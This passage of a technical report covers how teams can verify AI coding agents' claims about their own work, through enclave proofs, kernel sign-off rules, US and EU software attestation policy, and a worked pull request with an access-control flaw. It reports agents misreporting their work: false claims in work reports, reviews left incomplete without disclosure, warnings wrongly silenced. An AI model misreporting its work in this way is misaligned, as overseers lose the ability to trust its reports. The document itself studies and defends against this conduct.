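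In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used real hardware for the narrower purpose of proving to an online agent's users that a particular safety filter had processed each response. The filter ran in an enclave, a part of a server that the hardware isolates even from the server's owner. The cloud provider's system signed a fingerprint of the program in the enclave along with a fingerprint of the user's message and the response. The verifier caught every simulated attempt to change the filter, the signed document or the response. Running inside the enclave increased response times by 34% on average, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one.

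The filter was much less reliable than the proof that it had run. In tests, one filter caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

The same method could prove that a given version of a scanner, with given rules, ran on a given commit. In this case the agent should stay outside the enclave, because a program that can run arbitrary commands inside might interfere with the scanner. But a team that can rerun the scan on its own CI service gains little from such a proof. It would be more useful to a customer who wants evidence that a supplier scanned its code but isn't allowed to see the code.

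### The Linux kernel's sign-off line

All of these records can establish what a machine did, while the purpose of a sign-off is to name a person who answers for the change.

The Linux kernel requires a line such as `Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>` on every contribution. *Sign your work* explains that contributors who add this line certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to pass it on under an open-source license. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* page traces the practice to a lawsuit in the early 2000s, in which the SCO Group claimed that Linux contained its code. The kernel's maintainers wanted contributors to vouch for their right to submit code and wanted a record of who had handled each change.

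The certificate doesn't mention security or testing, so its text gives no reason to treat a sign-off as evidence that someone checked the code for vulnerabilities.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags," because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits an AI-assisted change must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the license, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the change.

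The page also has instructions for agents that find and fix bugs. An agent must try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, build and test the fix, and state explicitly if it couldn't do one of these things. It may never send anything to the maintainers itself. Requiring agents to state what they couldn't do is sensible because their admissions of incomplete work have so far proved more reliable than their claims of success.

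The rule grew out of a discussion at the kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the developer Sasha Levin promised to write it down but didn't commit to enforcing it. A team with access to the transcript can partly check whether the rule was followed by searching for the command that created the commit. If the agent ran `git commit -s`, which adds the sign-off automatically, the person named may never have seen the change. Even if the person ran the command, that doesn't prove they read the code.

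Editors can also add false authorship lines to commit messages. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes a bug in version 1.117 of the VS Code editor that credited Microsoft's Copilot as co-author of some commits even when the developer had turned AI features off. A commit message can therefore credit an AI that wasn't used or omit one that was.

The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 introduced a separate `Assisted-by` line to disclose the use of AI, with the agent's name and the model version. In July, *coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026) reduced this to `Assisted-by: LLM`, on the grounds that model names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. The version may not matter to someone reviewing a single patch, but rates of cheating differ a great deal between neighboring versions of a model, and without the version, nobody can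 later search for all the changes that a particularly unreliable model produced. A signed session record would preserve that information without advertising the model in the commit message.

### The US form for software suppliers

From 2022, the US government asked for a sign-off on a much larger scale. A memorandum from the White House budget office, M-22-18, led to a common form on which software suppliers vouched that they followed a set of secure development practices. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign it. CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo* reports that federal agencies couldn't buy from a supplier that was unable to vouch for its practices. The policy followed the SolarWinds breach, in which alleged Russian hackers got into government agencies.

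On January 23, 2026, the office's director, Russell Vought, issued M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, which rescinded the earlier memorandum. Agencies may still use the form but no longer have to. They must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set requirements that match their own risks.

Vought argues that the old policy imposed "unproven and burdensome" accounting, rewarded compliance over real investment in security, kept agencies from tailoring their requirements, and ignored insecure hardware. Nick Leiserson, a cybersecurity official under President Biden, told CyberScoop that the policy had used the government's purchasing power to improve software for everyone, and that nothing replaces it. He also disputed that the policy was burdensome. The government estimated that the form took three hours and 20 minutes of paperwork. Separate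 forms for each agency could take suppliers longer than one common form.

The two sides are measuring different kinds of work. Filling in the form took a few hours, but a supplier that didn't yet follow the practices would have had to adopt them first, which could take months. Leiserson sees that work as the benefit of the policy, while Vought doubts that it improved security. Neither offers data on whether suppliers that signed had fewer vulnerabilities, so it remains unclear whether the form worked.

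Neither side discusses how agents weaken the form. An agent can assemble the supporting evidence in minutes, which removes most of the paperwork. But the form's legal force came from the penalties for willfully false statements. If an agent wrongly reports that a company scans all its code and an executive signs in good faith, the form is false, but not willfully so. An agency that still uses the form could ask for the scan records from a system that the supplier's agents can't edit.

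### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union is moving in the opposite direction. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software, from baby monitors to apps, and sets the security requirements for the CE mark, which products need to be sold in the EU. The Act has been in force since December 2024, but its obligations take effect in stages, according to Telecompaper's *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*.

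The duty to report problems took effect first, on September 11, 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. According to Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), cybersecurity becomes a condition for selling digital products in the EU from December 2027.

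Before selling a product, the manufacturer will have to show that it meets the requirements. Article 32 of the Act determines who assesses this.

| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Photo editors, games | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, baby monitors | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognized standards or an equivalent; otherwise a third party |
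| Important, class II | Firewalls, systems for running virtual machines | A third party |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A European certification scheme if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

Open-source products in the two "important" classes can use self-assessment if their technical documentation is public.

Self-assessment for Class I products depends on standards that are only beginning to appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first one. A standard allows self-assessment only after the EU lists it in its Official Journal, and only for the requirements it covers. A maker of password managers that can't rely on such standards in time will need an outside assessor.

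Whichever route applies, the manufacturer must prepare technical documentation that includes a risk assessment and test reports, then sign a declaration that the product complies. A coding agent can draft most of this. Under self-assessment, no outsider has to read it before the product goes on sale, so an agent's false claim that a test passed could remain in the file until a regulator asks for it, perhaps after an attack. The manufacturer is responsible for the declaration regardless of who or what drafted the evidence.

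Assessment by a third party may help less than it seems to. Depending on the procedure, the assessor either examines the documentation and samples of the product or audits the manufacturer's quality system. If the assessor accepts an agent's test report without rerunning the tests, the outside assessment rests on the same unsupported claim as the manufacturer's own. The manufacturer also has a financial reason to check the report before submitting it. The Act allows fines of up to €5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for giving assessors or regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. Unlike the US form's penalties, these fines don't require the false statement to be willful.

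## Sorting the attestations in one pull request

One pull request from an agent can easily contain ten attestations. A program can settle some of them for less than a cent, others need an engineer's judgment, and a few don't matter enough to check. Four questions are enough to tell them apart:

1. Can a program decide the claim?
2. Can the agent alter the evidence or the check?
3. What does a false claim cost?
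4. How soon would somebody notice?

### From four questions to four treatments

The quickest way to start is to consider how much harm each claim could do if it were false, which depends on what somebody will decide because of it. Yang and colleagues recommend focusing on claims that determine what a team accepts, merges or deploys. A wrong count may do no harm, but anyone who believed the false report, mentioned earlier, that a fix was "already on that PR" could have released the software without the fix.

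A false claim also does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. Customers report a broken download button within the hour, but a security flaw can stay hidden much longer. *SWE-chat* reports that users typically find errors only when they actively inspect an agent's output. If the error is a security flaw, the first person to inspect the output may be an attacker.

The other two questions determine whether a program or a person should check each claim. A program can check some claims against the code and others against the record of the agent's session. If the agent can alter the evidence, the check has to run somewhere the agent can't access. If there is no such place, a person has to redo the work.

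| Answers | Treatment |
|---|---|
| No decision depends on the claim, or a false one would be cheap and soon noticed | Accept as a note |
| A program can decide it from the code, out of the agent's reach | Recompute independently |
| A program can decide it from the session record, which the agent can't edit | Compare with the transcript |
| Anything else | Require a responsible person |

Each claim gets the treatment in the first row that fits it. Accepting a claim as a note means people may read it but may not skip a check because of it.

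### An invented pull request

This example pull request is invented. A company stores documents for its customers in a web service written in Python, and an agent adds a download endpoint, which answers download requests. The endpoint has two routes, or address patterns, one for the current version of a document and one for earlier versions. Browsers fetch large files in pieces, so the agent also writes a small Rust extension that cuts the requested piece out of the file. The pull request's description contains ten attestations.

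| Claim | What would show it false | Who runs the check | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | A test that fails on the final commit | CI, with settings from the main branch | Recompute independently |
| The scan is clean | Any warning in a fresh scan, apart from the suppressed one | CI, as above | Recompute independently |
| The one suppression is justified | A file name that makes the service open a file outside its document folder | An engineer who traces where the name comes from | Require a responsible person |
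| The unsafe block is safe | A start and end position that make it read outside the file's data | CI runs Kani, with a harness that an engineer has read | Recompute independently |
| No secrets committed | A password or key in any commit on the branch | The code host's secret scanner | Recompute independently |
| No known vulnerabilities in dependencies | A package version on a public list of vulnerabilities | CI, now and every day after the merge | Recompute independently |
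| Every route checks ownership | A user who receives a document they have no right to see | CI, after an engineer writes down who may download what | Require a responsible person, then recompute |
| All files reviewed | A file in scope whose text never reached the agent | A program that reads the harness's transcript | Compare with the transcript |
| Threat model considered | Nothing definite | Nobody | Accept as a note |
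| Approved for release | No approval of the final commit by the person named | The release manager, using the code host's record | Require a responsible person |

The suppressed warning concerns a line that builds a file path from stored text. If customers could choose that text, a name such as `../../config/keys` might make the service open a file outside its document folder. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) lists this flaw, called path traversal, among the recurring weaknesses in 675 security-related pull requests by agents. In the example, the engineer finds that the upload code gives every file a random name and that no other code writes to the field that stores the name, so the suppression is justified for now.

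The secret scanner has to search every commit, because Git keeps deleted passwords in the project's history. If the scanner finds a real password, the team has to replace it, since anyone with a copy of the repository may have it.

A vulnerable dependency is usually easier to fix. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found that a patched version already existed for 86.58% of the vulnerable packages agents chose. But fixing 36.8% of the vulnerable choices required upgrading to a new major version, which can break the code that uses the package.

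"Threat model considered" is too vague to check, because an agent that wrote one sentence about attackers has arguably considered the threat model. In the experiment described earlier, most of the likely weaknesses that agents listed were wrong guesses. The claim can stay in the description as long as nobody relies on it. A team that wants to rely on a threat model should have a named person write down the threats and approve the claim.

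### Two claims that fail

Seven of the claims pass their checks. "All files reviewed" fails when a program compares the 14 files in scope with the transcript:

```text
in scope: 14   opened: 11
never opened:
  app/models/version.py
  app/storage/cleanup.py
  tests/test_sharing.py
```

This shows only that the review was incomplete, not that the code has a flaw. The fix is easy, because the team can have an agent review the three remaining files and correct the description in the meantime. Yang and colleagues advise keeping the part of a claim that the evidence supports, so the corrected description would be "11 of 14 files reviewed."

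The ownership claim fails more seriously. Here is the route for earlier versions, slightly simplified:

```python
@app.get("/documents/{doc_id}/versions/{version_id}/download")
def download_version(doc_id, version_id, user):
    check_access(user, doc_id)
    version = Version.get(version_id)
    return send_file(version)
```

The function checks that the user may open the document, then sends the version in the URL without checking that it belongs to that document. Suppose Ben owns document 7, and version 912 is Ana's salary letter. If Ben requests `/documents/7/versions/912/download`, the access check passes because document 7 is his, and the service sends him Ana's letter.

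A test for this case takes a few lines:

```python
def test_version_of_another_users_document(client, ana, ben):
    letter = upload(ana, "salary-letter.pdf")
    menu = upload(ben, "menu.pdf")
    url = f"/documents/{menu.id}/versions/{letter.version_id}/download"
    assert client.get(url, user=ben).status_code == 404
```

The test expects a 404 ("not found"), but the service returns 200 and sends the file, so CI reports `assert 200 == 404`. To fix this, the agent has to make the code search only the versions of document `doc_id`.

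The agent's claim that all tests passed was still true, because no earlier test had combined one user's document with another user's version. The release manager's approval was genuine too, but it covered a commit with a serious flaw. The fix creates a new commit, so CI has to rerun its checks and the release manager has to approve again.

One of the unopened files, `version.py`, shows that all documents share one sequence of version numbers. An agent that had read it might have noticed the problem.

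### Where mechanical checks stop

A simpler program would have passed the faulty code. It could list every route and confirm that each one calls `check_access`, as both routes do. In that sense, every route does check ownership. To find the flaw, somebody first has to write down what the check is supposed to achieve:

> A signed-in user can download a version only if they own its document or the owner currently shares that document with them. Any other request gets "not found."

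The rule includes several decisions that no program could work out from the code. Sharing gives access only while it lasts, and the company's support staff get no access. Another company might reasonably decide differently, and then the same code would need different tests.

Once the rule exists, a program can do most of the checking. It can create test users for an owner, a person with shared access and a stranger, then try every route as each of them, swapping in other people's document and version numbers. It can also fail any pull request that adds a route without specifying which rule applies to it. OWASP recommends writing authorization tests by hand. If an agent drafts them instead, an engineer should at least read the expected results, because a test that wrongly expects a 200 response would pass even though the route leaks data.

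The same limit applies to much stricter release gates. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a gate that requires an agent to collect signed results from separate services for tests, code review and security scans before deploying software. Each result is valid for one deployment and expires after a short time, and the agent can't forge it because it doesn't hold the services' keys. The example policy requires passing tests, at least 80% test coverage, two approvals, no unresolved review comments and no serious known vulnerabilities.

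The faulty download route could meet all of those conditions. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the design enforces whatever policy an organization states, and that the organization is responsible for stating the right one. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that mistakes about who should have access to what can get past both tests and scanners.

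### The work for 200 pull requests a month

Suppose a team receives 200 pull requests like this one a month, containing 2,000 attestations in all. Published rates give a rough idea of how many problems the checks would find.

| Problem | Published rate | In 200 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Work report with at least one false claim | 37.24% of reports (Yang and colleagues) | 74 |
| Incomplete review that doesn't disclose the gap | 54.6% of reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 109 |
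| Dependency with a known vulnerability | 2.46% of those added or updated, at about 1.12 per pull request (Singla and colleagues) | 5 or 6 |
| Possible password or key in the code | 0.9% of pull requests (Kraishan) | 2 |

These rates probably don't match any particular team's exactly. Yang and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether their findings apply inside companies, and the 54.6% comes from deliberately demanding reviews. If a team's agents opened every file in 90% of reviews but were no more honest about the other 10%, there would be 16 undisclosed gaps a month instead of 109.

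The rates for dependencies and passwords describe agents working in popular public projects from late 2024 to mid-2025. Kraishan's program searched for suspicious patterns without confirming that they were real secrets. Its rate ranged from 0.5% for Codex and Cursor to 3.3% for Claude Code, or about one to seven alerts per 200 pull requests.

Such figures can be too high or too low. Kraishan found risky patterns less often in agents' pull requests than in people's, while *SWE-chat* found that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits. The two studies used different scanners and different kinds of projects. After a month of checking, a team should replace all of these rates with its own.

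The time needed is easier to estimate, although some of the inputs are guesses:

| Task | Time for each pull request | Time per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the suppression | 15 minutes | 50 hours |
| Check the routes against the access rule | 10 minutes (a guess) | 33 hours |
| Read the change and decide on release | 20 minutes (a guess) | 67 hours |
| Total | 45 minutes | 150 hours |

The 15-minute estimate is based on *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which found that developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes on each scanner warning. The 10-minute estimate for routes applies if the access rule already exists. Writing the rule for the first time would take longer, but later pull requests can reuse it.

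Sorting out the false claims takes additional time. Disputes in Yang and colleagues' data took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user, so 74 disputes would take about 320 messages, or 11 hours at two minutes per message. This estimate is probably too high for minor errors, since the data includes only disputes that a user cared enough to start.

The total is about 160 hours, or a month of full-time work for one engineer. If people instead spent ten minutes on each of the 2,000 attestations, they would need 333 hours.

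### Whether the checks cost more than they save

The obvious objection is that hiring an engineer to check the agents' claims uses up much of the time the team adopted agents to save. Some companies have ruled out human review altogether. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

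The best evidence for the objection comes from a study of a company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though one would expect it to if human review had been catching many serious faults.

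But developers reverse a change only when they notice something wrong with it. The faulty download route works for every honest customer, so nobody would have a reason to remove it until Ana's letter turned up somewhere. He et al. caution that their measures miss defects and security incidents. The company also kept checking its code, with automated review growing from about 19% of pull requests to 84% over the same period. The result is a fairly good argument for spending less human time on faults that users will report anyway, but a poor one for skipping the ownership check.

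Rerunning the mechanical checks costs very little. GitHub's *Actions runner pricing* lists a standard two-core Linux machine at $0.006 a minute, with every job rounded up to a whole minute. If the checks take 30 billed minutes and each pull request needs three rounds of them, the monthly cost is

$$200 \times 3 \times 30 \times \$0.006 = \$108$$

At $100 an hour, 160 hours of an engineer's time cost $16,000. Even if the machines cost ten times as much as estimated, they would be a small part of the total cost, so a team gains almost nothing by skipping reruns.

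False alarms take more work because people have to investigate them. At Tencent, more than three-quarters of scanner warnings were false. Language models could help, since the best method that Du and colleagues tested removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, and none of the methods cost more than $0.12 per warning. But their tests covered three common programming errors and no security rules such as path traversal, and an agent in an earlier experiment wrongly silenced 19 of the 100 warnings it had judged false. A team could safely use a model to decide which warnings an engineer reads first. Letting it dismiss security warnings would save more time, but then one model would be judging suppressions that another wrote.

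CI produces false alarms as well. *Flaky* builds pass on one run and fail on another even though the code hasn't changed. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) found that 67.73% of the builds that developers had rerun were flaky. The rate for all builds must be much lower, since developers mostly rerun the ones they already suspect. Flaky builds mainly cause delay, but a team that gets used to rerunning failures until they pass may do the same when a failure is real.

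Whether a particular check is worthwhile depends on both kinds of error. *Bounded Loops* (2026) defines $\alpha$ as the share of defective work that a check accepts and $\beta$ as the share of correct work that it rejects. If $p$ is the chance that the claim is false, $L$ the loss from believing a false claim, $c$ the cost of the check and $k$ the cost of investigating a false alarm, the check pays for itself when

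$$p\,(1-\alpha)\,L > c + (1-p)\,\beta\,k$$

In an example with invented numbers, the ownership check takes ten minutes of an engineer's time ($17) and the claim is false 5% of the time. The tests miss a fifth of the flaws and wrongly reject 5% of correct code, at $50 each time. The right side comes to about $19, so the check is worthwhile if a leak would cost more than about $480. Giving one customer's salary letter to another would probably cost far more than that. If an agent claims to have added six tests, and a mistake in the number would cost nobody more than a few cents, even a minute of checking would cost more than it saves.

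The objection is therefore right about people's time, which is the scarce resource. A team can't count on AI reviewers to free up that time, either. *Level Up!* reports a survey in which developers whose teams had adopted AI review didn't find it any easier to keep up. Delay matters too. Siddiq and colleagues found that agents' security-related pull requests spent a median of 3.92 hours in review before merging, compared with 0.11 hours for their other pull requests.

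Having agents make fewer attestations would save time. CI already reports whether the tests pass, the scan is clean and the dependencies have known vulnerabilities, so the pull request description doesn't need to repeat those results. Replacing the unsafe block with safe Rust would remove the need for another attestation.
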